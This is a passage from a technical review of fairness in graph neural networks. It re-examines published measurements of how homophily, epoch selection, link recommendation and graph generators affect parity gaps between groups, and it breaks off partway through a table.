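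On average, this difference rose by 8.6 points on Tolokers-Fair and 13.6 on Pokec-Fair, and fell by 3.4 on FB-Penn94-Fair. Loveland and Koutra report a "near-linear" relationship between this change and the distance between the training and test distributions, which was 0.082 for Tolokers-Fair, 0.179 for Pokec-Fair and 0.037 for FB-Penn94-Fair. Three points are few for such a claim, and these do not lie near a line. The change rises about five times as steeply between the two smallest distances as between the two largest.

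The largest rise, 24 points, was for the GraphSAGE version of FairGNN on Pokec-Fair. In the ordinary split, its gap was 70 points smaller than that of the MLP, which doesn't use a graph, and in the shifted split it was still 46 points smaller.

Subtracting the MLP also makes the source of a change hard to identify, because the MLP's own gap can differ between splits. On Tolokers-Fair, both NIFTY models were at least 56 points less accurate than the MLP. They probably put nearly everyone in the smaller class, which would give them a parity gap close to zero. If so, the MLP's gap must have fallen from about 20 points to about 7. The gaps of the GCN, GraphSAGE and LINKX would also have fallen, and the reported loss of fairness would come from the drop in the MLP's gap.

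#### The rewiring experiment

The three datasets differ in many ways besides homophily, so Loveland and Koutra also rewired each graph into two versions, with average targets for local label homophily of 0.23 and 0.77. Their algorithm moves an edge where the change brings both ends closer to their targets, and adds edges if moving them is not enough. It does not change people's features or labels. The rewired graphs came close to the targets for two datasets but less so for Pokec-Fair.

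They then repeated the comparison of ordinary and shifted splits. In the homophilous versions, the parity gap relative to the MLP rose by 8.8 points on average, although it fell in four of the 21 cases. The largest rise was 30 points, for NIFTY with GraphSAGE on Pokec-Fair. In the heterophilous versions, the gap fell by 5.4 points on average, but on FB-Penn94-Fair it rose by an average of 3 points.

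The main result suggests that people whose neighbours mostly differ from them do worst when the rest of the graph is homophilous. The paper's theorem does not predict this. With 15 neighbours and a training homophily of 0.77, its formula gives a smaller absolute gap for anyone with local homophily between 0.16 and 0.77 than for someone at the training level. That range should include most people in the test set with unusual local homophily.

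Prediction errors may be a better explanation. In the homophilous versions, accuracy relative to the MLP fell in 18 of the 21 comparisons, by as much as 35 points. A model that has learned to rely on neighbours' labels will often misclassify someone whose neighbours have different labels, and these errors can differ by group if neighbours' labels also differ by group. To test this, researchers would need the size and direction of each model's own gap for people at each level of local homophily.

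## What happens to bias when the graph is added: the measurements

According to Kariotakis and Konar, studies have shown that message passing amplifies bias in homophilous graphs and leads to unequal outcomes. A probe can test whether adding the graph increases leakage, and comparing parity gaps can test whether the graph makes predictions more unequal.

### What a probe recovers on Pokec-z

In the probe comparison mentioned earlier, Lin and colleagues trained both models to predict users' working field without using region as a feature. They then sorted users into ten bins by the share of their neighbours who came from the larger region.

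The MLP's probe guessed the larger region even for users from the smaller region whose neighbours were all from the smaller region too. The GCN's probe did much better on these users. Most users whose neighbours came mostly from the larger region lived there themselves, so the MLP's constant guess was usually right for them and the GCN's probe had little room to improve on it.

The MLP's layer may contain some information about region even if the probe guesses the same region for every user. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) gives counts that put 64% of labelled Pokec-z users in the larger region. With that split, a probe relying on a clue that would be right only 54% of the time for two equal groups would place over 99% of users in the larger region. If averaging made the clue four times as strong, roughly the earlier estimate for this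 graph, the probe would correctly identify 37% of users from the smaller region. The difference between the two probes is therefore good evidence that the graph increased leakage, but it understates how much the MLP leaked.

Pokec-z is also a dataset where the effect should be easy to find, because about 95% of its edges join users from the same region. Nobody seems to have published a probe on Bail, which would be a harder test because the theory predicts that averaging makes race more difficult to recover there.

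### Parity gaps with and without the graph

Qian and colleagues compared the two models' predictions on six datasets. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, with accuracy in per cent and parity gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP parity gap | GCN parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 ± 1.4 | 71.5 ± 1.2 | 7.3 ± 6.4 | 36.7 ± 11.6 |
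| Bail | 88.1 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 7.4 ± 0.9 |
| Credit | 76.9 ± 1.9 | 73.6 ± 0.8 | 2.3 ± 4.5 | 11.5 ± 1.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 ± 1.1 | 69.4 ± 0.2 | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 4.8 ± 1.0 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 0.5 | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 7.8 ± 0.8 |
| NBA | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |

The GCN had a larger parity gap than the MLP on five of the six datasets, but all the big increases were on German, Bail and Credit, whose graphs researchers built by linking similar records. On the three real networks, the GCN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP, and their parity gaps differed by at most 2 points. The NBA result depends on the measure, because the parity gap fell but the opportunity gap rose from 0.8 to 3.3 points.

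For each model, Qian and colleagues reported the version from the training epoch with the smallest combined parity and opportunity gap on validation data, choosing among epochs with accuracy and two related scores within 10% of the best. This rule can favour a model that puts everyone in the same class, since such a model has no gap.

On Credit, some of the MLP runs almost certainly predicted the same class for everyone. About 77.9% of card holders belong to the larger class, so predicting that class every time is 77.9% accurate. If four of the five runs did this and the fifth had an accuracy of 73.0% and a parity gap of 11.3 points, the means and standard deviations of both measures would match the published ones. So would the figures for the opportunity gap and the F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the positive cases. The one MLP run that distinguished between people would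 then have had nearly the same accuracy and parity gap as the GCN. The apparent fivefold increase on Credit is therefore poor evidence that the graph adds bias.

A milder version of this problem affects German. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the MLP classed about 92% of clients as good risks and the GCN about 72%, so the MLP refused fewer clients, which left less room for a gap between men and women. Still, a gap of 37 points is hard to explain by accuracy alone. In a version of the earlier loan example with German's repayment rates, the most accurate rule that uses gender has a gap of at most about 11 points. Perhaps averaging left men and women in two tight clusters, so a threshold between them split clients largely by gender. The test set is also small. Qian and colleagues' single-run accuracies are consistent with 250 test clients, of whom about 78 would be women, and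 the sampling error in the gap would then be around 6 points.

### Does homophily explain the increases?

The parity gap rose by 6.7 points on Bail, where adjusted sensitive homophily is 0.04, but by only 2.0 points on Pokec-z and 1.3 on Pokec-n, where it is about 0.89. This is evidence against sensitive homophily driving the gap, because the most homophilous graphs should then show the largest increases.

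In Qian and colleagues' table, 52.2% of Bail's edges join defendants of the same race. This is the sum of six of the ten edge types (11.6%, 6.9%, 17.2%, 4.9%, 5.8% and 5.8%), one of which has a misprinted column heading but can be identified from the effects listed below it. Random edges would give 50.0%, because the two groups are almost equal in size. The counts in *FairSIN* give about 54%. Sasaki reports 63%, which would be enough for averaging to increase leakage, but that table seems to have swapped its group and label columns for Pokec, so the lower figures are more credible.

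#### What else could raise the gap on Bail

Part of the answer is that edges can pass on a difference between groups without favouring either group. In Bail, 78% of edges join defendants with the same label, and 41% of one racial group have the positive label, compared with 34% of the other. Counting every edge from both ends, 38% of the first group's neighbours have the positive label, compared with 30% of the second group's. Since the features predict the label well, averages over neighbours probably differ by race about as much as the labels do.

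The MLP's small gap also needs explaining. If a classifier had the same error rates for both races, its parity gap would be

$$\Delta_Y\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

where $\Delta_Y$ is the difference between the groups' true rates, 7.5 points here, and TPR and FPR are the shares of truly positive and truly negative people whom it classes as positive. The published scores imply rates of about 74% and 3% for the MLP, and 79% and 12% for the GCN. Both models would then have a gap of about 5 points. The GCN's actual gap is a little higher, while the MLP's is much lower, so the MLP's errors must have offset most of the difference in the labels. Selecting epochs for small gaps may have helped to produce this.

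*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* argues that how strongly an edge affects message passing depends on its position in the graph, such as whether it belongs to a hub or a triangle, as well as on homophily. Same-race edges could therefore have more influence than their share of the edges suggests, but nobody appears to have checked this for Bail.

#### The same people with different edges

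Qian and colleagues altered the edges of their three constructed graphs but kept everyone's features and labels the same, so their results are a more direct test of homophily than comparisons between datasets.

| Graph | Same-group edges | Same-label edges | GCN accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 0.52 | 0.78 | 84.5 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Bail, altered | 0.65 | 0.78 | 92.2 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
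| German | 0.80 | 0.59 | 71.5 | 36.7 | 28.8 |
| German, altered | 0.79 | 0.75 | 82.1 | 24.5 | 6.2 |
| Credit | 0.96 | 0.74 | 73.6 | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| Credit, altered | 0.95 | 0.94 | 82.6 | 16.9 | 24.3 |

In Bail, the share of same-race edges rose by 13 points while the share of same-label edges stayed constant. The parity gap rose by only 2.6 points and the opportunity gap hardly changed. In German and Credit, the share of same-group edges stayed nearly constant while the share of same-label edges rose. Both gaps shrank in German but grew in Credit.

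A plausible reason for the Credit result is that the alteration helped only one age group. All the edges that Qian and colleagues removed joined people in the larger group who had different labels. Members of that group then had the same label as 95% of their neighbours, up from 74%, while this share stayed at about 68% for the smaller group. In German, it rose for both genders, from 60% to 81% for men and from 56% to 67% for women. The accuracy gains in all three graphs are partly artificial, because Qian and colleagues used everyone's true labels to choose the edges, including those the model later had to predict.

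The synthetic graph Syn-1 shows the same mechanism under controlled conditions. It has 5,000 nodes in two groups, with almost equal shares of positive labels in each. Edges between nodes with label 0 are twice as likely in group 0 as in group 1. The MLP correctly classified 82% of the label-0 nodes in group 0 and 77% in group 1. The GCN correctly classified 95% and 79%, and the parity gap rose from 1.8 to 11.0 points. About 68% of edges join members of the same group, but this homophily alone would not produce the gap, because a graph with symmetric edge probabilities between the groups could be just as homophilous and still help both equally.

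*One Fits All* (2024) measures the parity gap in a single GCN's predictions on Pokec-z, a real social network, and finds 3.9 points by region, 18.7 by hair colour and 33.1 by age. Friendships surely follow region far more closely than hair colour, yet region has the smallest gap. This is only a hint, because there is no MLP for comparison and age may be directly related to a person's working field.

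### Sport: a large gap that the labels require

The choice of reference matters most in Sport, the Twitter graph of basketball and baseball players. When Qian and colleagues added the graph, the parity gap between black and white players rose from 30.4 to 81.1 points, while accuracy rose from 66.9% to 95.2%. The label is the player's sport, and 92.3% of one racial group have the positive label, compared with 6.8% of the other. A perfect classifier would therefore have a parity gap of 85.5 points, which is larger than the GCN's.

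High accuracy makes a large gap unavoidable here. Within each group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels by no more than the group's error rate, so

$$\Delta_{SP} \ge \Delta_Y - (e_0 + e_1)$$

where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the two error rates. The groups in Sport are nearly equal in size, so the error rates add up to about twice the overall error. Any model with the GCN's accuracy must have a parity gap of at least about 76 points, while one with the MLP's accuracy could have a gap as small as 19.

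Qian and colleagues say that using graph structure often makes predictions significantly less fair across all seven of their new datasets, by both the parity gap and the opportunity gap. On Sport, however, the opportunity gap fell from 9.0 points with the MLP to 3.5 with the GCN, so the GCN treated the two races more equally among players with the positive label.

The next table compares the parity gaps of both models with the gap in the labels, calculated from the published group counts. Syn-2 is a second synthetic graph, in which the labels do differ by group.

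| Dataset | Gap in labels | MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 85.5 | 30.4 | 81.1 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| Bail | 7.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| German | 7.5 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Credit | 5.6 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 11.0 |

The GCN's gap is larger than the MLP's on all seven datasets, but larger than the gap in the labels on only four: both synthetic graphs, German and Credit. Credit is doubtful evidence of amplification when the GCN is compared with the MLP, because the MLP's predictions there are constant. The comparison with the labels avoids this problem, so it makes Credit fairly convincing evidence.

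### Later reruns

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues (2026) also tested both models, with different samples and settings. Their German graph uses age instead of gender as the sensitive attribute and connects each client to the ten most similar clients.

| Dataset | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP parity gap | GCN parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n (6,185 users) | 62.3 | 69.0 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Pokec-z (7,659 users) | 66.7 | 67.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
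| Compas | 67.0 | 65.9 | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| German (age) | 76.8 | 67.6 | 18.1 | 0.8 |
| NBA | 64.4 | 61.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The average gap is almost the same for the MLP (8.5 points) and the GCN (8.6), but only because large changes on individual datasets cancel out. The graph added 9 to 10 points on Pokec-n and Compas and appears to have removed 17 on German. The German result is weak evidence about fairness, because that GCN ranked clients barely better than chance. On NBA, the GCN put every player in the same class.

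The increase on Pokec-n depends heavily on which graph-free model the GCN is compared with. The gap was 8.7 points for logistic regression, 6.2 for XGBoost and 1.8 for LightGBM (the last two combine many decision trees). The GCN's gap was only 1 point larger than logistic regression's but more than five times LightGBM's, and LightGBM was slightly more accurate than the GCN. Tuning may also explain part of these differences, because Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tuned each model separately.

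Three other studies measured a plain GCN but no MLP, and their GCN results disagree. They are *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024), *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The table gives parity gaps by region.

| Source | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|
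| Lin and colleagues | 8.9 | – |
| Qian and colleagues | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| *One Fits All* | 3.9 | – |
| Dong and colleagues | 10.4 | 14.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8.2 | 2.8 |

On Pokec-n, the largest reported gap is ten times the smallest. These differences between studies are much larger than the 1 to 2 points that the graph added in Qian and colleagues' comparison, so comparing an MLP's gap from one paper with a GCN's from another cannot isolate the graph's effect. Which of the two samples has the larger gap also varies between studies.

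Results for Bail and Credit are more consistent. On Bail, *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* reports a gap of 5.7 points, Qian and colleagues report 7.4, and Lin and colleagues report 8.5. All three are close to the gap in the labels. On Credit, Zhu and colleagues measured a gap of 11.9 points, and Qian and colleagues measured 11.5.

### Objections to the usual datasets

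Qian and colleagues criticise the redundant edges of the constructed graphs, and they also criticise the three real networks. On Pokec-z and NBA, the GCN is about as fair as the MLP, which leaves little bias for a fairness method to remove. On both Pokec samples, an MLP does roughly as well as methods designed for fairness, so it is unclear why those methods are needed there. Researchers also usually merge several labels into two, which can misrepresent the original data.

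They conclude that the graph structure of all six datasets provides little useful information. That is too broad, because their GCN was more accurate than the MLP on each of the three real networks. The conclusion fits the constructed graphs much better.

Sasaki's counts give some support to the concern about labels. About 29% of labelled users have the positive label in the full Pokec-z, compared with 50% in the smaller sample that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used. Versions of a dataset with the same name can also have different edges. Qian and colleagues' version of Credit has 1.4 million edges and Dong and colleagues' has about 200,000, so a card holder has on average about 95 neighbours in the first and 13 in the second.

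Qian and colleagues designed their replacement datasets so that the graph would both improve predictions and amplify bias. This makes sense for testing fairness methods, which need some bias to remove. But the datasets therefore cannot show how often graphs amplify bias in practice.

Sasaki considers the usual datasets too small and too similar to each other, and built three larger ones from public knowledge bases. Their nodes are people and their edges are relationships such as parent and child. In experiments with 96 combinations of method, architecture and stopping rule, more accurate models tended to have larger gaps on these new graphs, but smaller gaps on Bail and the two full Pokec samples.

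In the largest new graph, drawn from Wikidata, the labels explain much of the conflict between accuracy and parity. The task is to identify politicians, and 77% of the labelled men are politicians compared with 21% of the labelled women, so an accurate model must have a large parity gap, as in Sport. Label differences cannot be the main reason for the conflict in the graph from YAGO, another knowledge base, where label rates differ by only 2 percentage points between people from Western and non-Western countries.

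### How the choice of epoch changes the result

A model's parity gap changes during training, so researchers have to decide which epoch to report. Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY, a method for fairer GNNs, on the German dataset and applied three rules from earlier work for choosing the epoch.

| Rule | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fairest epoch above preset accuracy and AUC thresholds | 69.2 | 2.6 |
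| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 8.2 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6 | 5.6 |

AUC measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The first two selection rules give the same accuracy, but the gap between groups is three times as large under one as under the other. The original NIFTY paper selected its own model by lowest loss and its competitor, FairGNN, by highest AUC, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the selection rules.

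Selecting models by AUC can also yield a useless classifier, because a model can rank people well and still place all of them on the same side of the threshold. On NBA, the selected version of FairGNN had an AUC of 79.8% but gave no player the positive label. Its accuracy was 47.9%, and both fairness gaps were exactly zero.

Qian and colleagues apply the same selection rule to every model, which makes their comparisons more even. However, the rule requires the group membership of everyone in the validation data and favours small gaps, so their results do not show how unequal a model would be if its developer had selected for accuracy alone. Using a common rule also does not remove the noise. In a second experiment with NIFTY on German, the lowest-loss rule gave a parity gap of 1.1 points, the smallest of the three rules, whereas in the first it gave 8.2 points, the largest.

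## Link prediction and recommendation: when predictions reshape the graph

A social network can use its users' representations to suggest new friends. Unlike a prediction about a loan, these suggestions can change the graph. If the model favours people from the same group and users accept its suggestions, the network becomes more divided, and the next model trains on it.

### How a model scores a possible link

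The usual score for a possible link is the inner product of the two representations: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability:

$$f(v,u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_v^\top h_u}}$$

The inner product is high when two representations are long and point in the same direction. In a homophilous network, averaging over neighbours gives members of a group similar directions. Suppose each person in the loan example has ten features, each as informative about gender as income is. Before averaging, a random same-gender pair scores higher than a random mixed-gender pair 60% of the time. After one round with 15 friends at $h = 0.95$, this rises to 99%. At $h = 0.60$, the break-even point for leakage, it stays at 60%.

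These figures assume the two people have no friends in common. If they share friends, their averages contain some of the same numbers, which raises their score further.

For two equal groups, the average inner product is higher for same-group pairs than for cross-group pairs by $\tfrac12\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the group means. This counts each person as paired with themselves, which hardly matters in a large network. The difference is never negative, so this kind of score cannot favour cross-group pairs on average. Even on the dating site where 90% of ties join a man and a woman, two men's averages point in the same direction, so the model would tend to match men with men.

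### The dyadic parity gap

A dyad is a pair of nodes. Dyadic fairness requires a model to predict links at the same rate within groups and between them, and the dyadic parity gap measures how far it falls short:

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(v,u)\mid s_v=s_u]-\mathbb{E}[f(v,u)\mid s_v\neq s_u]\,\big|$$

Suppose two men have the representations 2 and 1, and two women have −1 and −2. The inner product is 2 for both same-gender pairs, which gives each a link probability of 0.88. The four mixed pairs have inner products of −1, −2, −2 and −4, and their link probabilities average 0.13, which is 75 percentage points lower.

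Kariotakis and Konar use yes-or-no decisions for node classification but probabilities for link prediction, because link predictors usually rank candidates and have no natural threshold. They test on the existing edges plus a sample of unconnected pairs, which greatly affects the gap. Suppose there are two equal groups, 95% of edges fall within a group, and the test contains as many unconnected pairs as edges. Then 66% of the same-group pairs in the test are real edges, compared with 9% of the cross-group pairs. A perfect predictor would have a gap of 56 points. Over all possible pairs in a network the size of Pokec, the same predictor would have a gap close to zero, because very few pairs of users are friends.

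Gaps can't be compared across studies that sample pairs differently. The equal-opportunity version of the gap covers only pairs that are linked, so a perfect predictor always scores zero on it.

### A bound on the gap

Kariotakis and Konar also prove a limit on the dyadic parity gap, a counterpart to their bound for node classification:

$$\Delta \le L\,Q\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2\Big(2\delta+\sum_k(2\alpha_k+w_k)\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(C_k)}\Big)$$

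$L$, $\delta$ and $C_k$ have the same meanings as in that bound, and $L$ is 1/4 for the sigmoid. $Q$ is the length of the longest representation, $\alpha_k$ is group $k$'s share of all same-group pairs, and $w_k$ is the share of cross-group pairs that include a member of group $k$. $\Sigma$ is an optional matrix that weights the features in the inner product. Without $\Sigma$, and with two equal groups that each have a spread of $s$, the bound simplifies to $Q(\delta/2+s)$.

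In the four-person example, the bound is 400 points, which is too high to rule out any gap. As in node classification, shrinking the representations lowers the bound without changing decisions. Dividing them by four lowers the bound to 25 points and the actual gap from 75 points to 7, but a site that suggests the highest-scoring links would suggest the same ones.

Earlier bounds, including one in Kose and Shen's *FairWire* (2024), limit the gap in the inner products before the sigmoid. To get from representations to links, they use only the distance between group means. This agrees with the formula $\tfrac12\delta^2$, since equal means give equal average inner products. Spread affects the average probabilities only because the sigmoid is curved. In practice the effect of spread may be small, since Kariotakis and Konar found a gap near zero after forcing the group means to be equal.

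### How much of the gap comes from the graph

In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the gap follows the graph's structure. They wrote a graph generator and fitted it to three real networks: political blogs grouped by affiliation, and Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorships, both grouped by gender.

The generator adds people one at a time, and each newcomer prefers well-connected people and members of their own group. The chance of linking to person $v$ is proportional to

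$$\deg(v) + (e^{\beta}-1)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{same group}\}$$

Group membership has no effect at $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 2$, sharing the newcomer's group adds a bonus of 6.4, so someone with 5 links counts as having 11.4. The same bonus makes little difference for someone with 100 links, who counts as having 106.4.

For each type of network, Marey and colleagues combined 32 values of $\beta$ with 32 divisions of the population into two groups, which gave 1,024 graphs per random seed. On each graph they trained a GCN and two models that don't use message passing to recommend ten links per person. The two other models were Node2Vec, which learns representations from random walks, and singular value decomposition (SVD), which compresses the table of edges.

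They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict each model's gap from measures of the graph's structure. These measures include assortativity, another name for adjusted homophily, and differences between groups in number of links, centrality and access to information. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the gap that the random forest explains, and how much of that R² the forest reaches using assortativity alone.

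| Gap | Network type | R², all measures | Assortativity alone, GCN | Node2Vec | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | political blogs | 0.99–1.00 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Parity | friendship | 0.99 | 89% | 88% | 81% |
| Parity | co-authorship | 0.99–1.00 | 95% | 95% | 83% |
| Opportunity | political blogs | 0.91–0.93 | 92% | 89% | 95% |
| Opportunity | friendship | 0.97 | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Opportunity | co-authorship | 0.93–0.96 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

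Homophily therefore predicts the gap almost as well for Node2Vec and SVD as for the GCN, so the effect does not require message passing. Any method that learns from existing edges can learn that most of them connect members of the same group. Measurements on real networks fit this. Liu, Chen and Imani (2024), in *Promoting fairness in link prediction with graph enhancement*, compared Node2Vec with a graph autoencoder, a GNN that learns to reconstruct the edges.

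| Network | Groups | Parity gap, graph autoencoder | Parity gap, Node2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed citations | topic | 20.9 ± 12.5 | 19.1 ± 11.9 |
| DBLP co-authors | continent | 7.4 ± 4.0 | 8.4 ± 5.3 |
| Google+ | gender | 6.4 ± 2.1 | 7.9 ± 4.7 |
| Facebook | gender | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 1.7 ± 1.4 |

The two methods differ by less than 2 points on every network, well within the variation between runs.

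The R² values of Marey and colleagues probably overstate how predictable the gap would be in real networks. Within each network type, their graphs differ only in $\beta$, the group sizes and chance. A dozen structural measures are enough to work out $\beta$ and the group sizes, which largely determine the gap. Real networks differ in many more ways. Raising $\beta$ also changes several measures at once, so the strong result for assortativity does not show that the other measures are unimportant.

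#### Graphs with the same homophily

To separate these influences, Marey and colleagues ran methods designed for fair link prediction on a smaller set of 256 graphs per network type. They ranked the graphs by assortativity, by the gap and by each of the other structural measures. They then removed the part of the gap ranking and of each other measure's ranking that assortativity could explain, and checked whether the gap was still correlated with that measure.

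The parity gap tended to be larger when the groups differed more in how strongly links concentrate on a few popular people, how mixed their neighbourhoods are, or how easily information reaches them. For the opportunity gap, the direction of its correlation with these differences varied with the method and the network.

This is good evidence that homophily alone does not determine the gap, but weaker evidence about which other factors do. Two of these graphs with the same assortativity differ mainly in the relative size of their groups. Group size affects all the other measures, so it could explain much of the correlation. A generator with a separate setting for each measure would show more clearly which ones affect the gap.

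### The feedback loop

On a single snapshot of a graph, a link predictor can only reproduce or exaggerate the existing homophily in its predictions. On a live platform, it can also make the graph itself more homophilous. Users accept some of the suggested links, which raises the share of same-group edges, and the platform then retrains its model on the new graph.

Suppose 72% of friendships are within a gender, and the recommender doubles the odds that a suggested friend has the same gender. Then 84% of its suggestions are same-gender. In each round, accepted suggestions replace a random tenth of all friendships. If the platform never retrains the model, the share of same-gender friendships rises to 80% after ten rounds and then levels off at 84%. If it retrains after every round and the model keeps doubling the odds, the share is only slightly higher after ten rounds, at 82%, but it keeps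 rising and reaches 97% after fifty.

*How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop. It distinguishes choice homophily, which comes from people's own tendencies, from induced homophily, which comes from the network and its algorithms. In the model, each type of interaction has a base rate $\mu$, and every interaction temporarily makes further ones of the same type more likely. The long-run rate is $\mu/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the average number of further interactions that each one directly triggers. If same-group and cross-group interactions have equal base rates, but $a$ is 0.6 within groups and 0.2 between them, 67% of interactions end up within groups, and all of that imbalance is induced.

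Their main measure is the within-group share of the current interaction rate. Counting all past interactions instead would hide recent changes, because older interactions would outweigh those made under a new recommender. They simulated a network with three groups and compared recommenders trained once with those retrained halfway through the run. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Recommender | Within-group share, trained once | Retrained | Parity gap, trained once | Retrained |
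|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75% | 80% | 37 | 43 |
| CrossWalk | 73% | 81% | 35 | 43 |
| Node2Vec | 63% | 65% | 20 | 20 |
| FairDrop | 63% | 61% | 17 | 17 |

Retraining the GCN made the network more divided, but retraining Node2Vec hardly changed it. This is consistent with Marey and colleagues, who show that both models' gaps rise with homophily but not that the gaps are equally large. Although CrossWalk is designed for fairness, retraining it raised its share by 8 points, more than for the GCN, an effect that a test on a fixed graph cannot detect.

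People's group membership never changes in this simulation, but traits such as political opinions can change along with friendships. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* studies this case by combining simulated recommendations with a model of opinion change. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, summarise its finding that recommenders can help create echo chambers if the network starts out highly homophilous. According to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), researchers still understand little about how homophily interacts with the tendency to befriend friends of friends when opinions also change.

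### Which group gets recommended

A dyadic gap does not show which group receives the suggestions. Fabbri and colleagues measured a minority's exposure, its share of all people recommended. They started from 500,000 users of the Spanish social network Tuenti, divided by age, and changed group labels and links to create networks with different levels of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions from among their friends' friends and accepted one on average.

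If everyone creates the same number of links, we can calculate the minority's initial share of incoming links from the settings of the four altered networks.

| Minority's share of users | Share of the minority's links that go to the minority | Share of the majority's links that go to the minority | Minority's share of incoming links | Exposure over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% | rises |
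| 45% | 95% | 45% | 67.5% | rises |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% | rises |
| 30% | 5% | 30% | 22.5% | falls slightly |

The minority's exposure rose where it already received more links than its size would suggest, and fell where it received fewer. The recommenders seem to have widened an existing advantage or disadvantage. In the third network, where both groups are homophilous, the minority still gains exposure. But about four fifths of its incoming links come from its own members, so more exposure does not necessarily mean more contact with the majority.

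Even when a group gains exposure overall, most of its members may not benefit. With some recommenders, the most popular 1% of the minority in the first network received over three quarters of the minority's exposure after only five rounds. How users chose among the suggestions made little difference, but Fabbri and colleagues did not test users who prefer their own group. Their simulation also leaves out friendships that form without a recommendation, and it never removes links.

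In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) kept the number of links constant instead. In each of 30 rounds, everyone in their networks of 1,000 people accepted the top suggestion and dropped a random existing link. They found that minorities can lose visibility, defined as their share of the top-ranked people, especially when each group prefers the other.

Friend-of-friend suggestions show how this can happen. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of users, and both groups send 90% of their links to the other group. The minority then receives 66% of all links. But two steps along such links usually lead back to the starting group, so only about 37% of friend-of-friend suggestions are minority users.

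Four of the five recommenders that Ferrara and colleagues tested favoured people who were already popular. The fifth, Node2Vec, made incoming links more equal over time, possibly because the researchers ranked its suggestions by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a representation, whereas an inner product favours longer ones.

In an article by the Complexity Science Hub, Lisette Espín-Noboa, a co-author of that study, suggests that minorities could become more visible if they created more links or if the majority linked to them more often. By the table's calculation, the first suggestion can backfire. If the minority in the last row doubled its activity, its share of incoming links would fall from 22.5% to 18.5%, because nearly all the new links would go to the majority. If the minority in the first row did the same, its share would rise from 14% to 17%.

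#### Evidence from real platforms

The best-known study with platform data is *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* by Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018). According to slides by Stoica (2020), men were a minority in the Instagram data but held most of the best-connected positions, and the imbalance grew when the researchers counted recommendations instead of connections. Men made up 48% of the 0.1% of users with the most likes and comments but received 74% of the recommendations, according to NYU Journalism Projects' *How algorithms pick winners and losers*. That is about three times as many per man as per woman. In the same piece, Stoica says the algorithms amplified the glass ceiling but did not create it.

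The network in this study is real, but the researchers generated the recommendations by running two standard algorithms on it, one based on shared neighbours and one on two-step random walks. The result shows what these algorithms would suggest, not what Instagram showed users or what they accepted.

Some evidence comes from deployed recommenders, but it concerns popularity. Ferrara and colleagues describe an earlier study of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, which found that the most popular users gained substantially more than average from its suggestions. Perez and colleagues applied their measure to political interactions on Twitter around the German election of 2021, with groups inferred from hashtags. Interactions were strongly divided throughout, and the division peaked in July. They make no causal claim, and the campaign could explain the peak without any algorithmic effect.

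None of these studies measures how much a platform's own recommender changed the share of same-group links. A platform could measure this by using a different model to suggest links to a random sample of users, then comparing the links they form with those formed by other users.

### Models that generate whole graphs

A graph generator learns from a real network and produces an artificial one with similar properties, which researchers can share without revealing who knows whom. If the generator exaggerates homophily, every model trained on its output may learn that exaggeration. Many recent generators are diffusion models. Their training gradually corrupts a graph with noise, for instance by adding and deleting edges at random, and teaches a neural network to reverse the process. It can then turn random noise into a new graph.

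Kose and Shen used a diffusion model called GraphMaker to generate ten artificial versions of each of four graphs. They trained GCN link predictors on the original and artificial graphs and tested every predictor on the same real links.

| Network | Parity gap, original | Parity gap, artificial | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27.7 | 35.7 | 94.9 | 87.3 |
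| Citeseer | 29.1 | 37.6 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| Amazon Photo | 32.6 | 33.5 | 96.9 | 94.5 |
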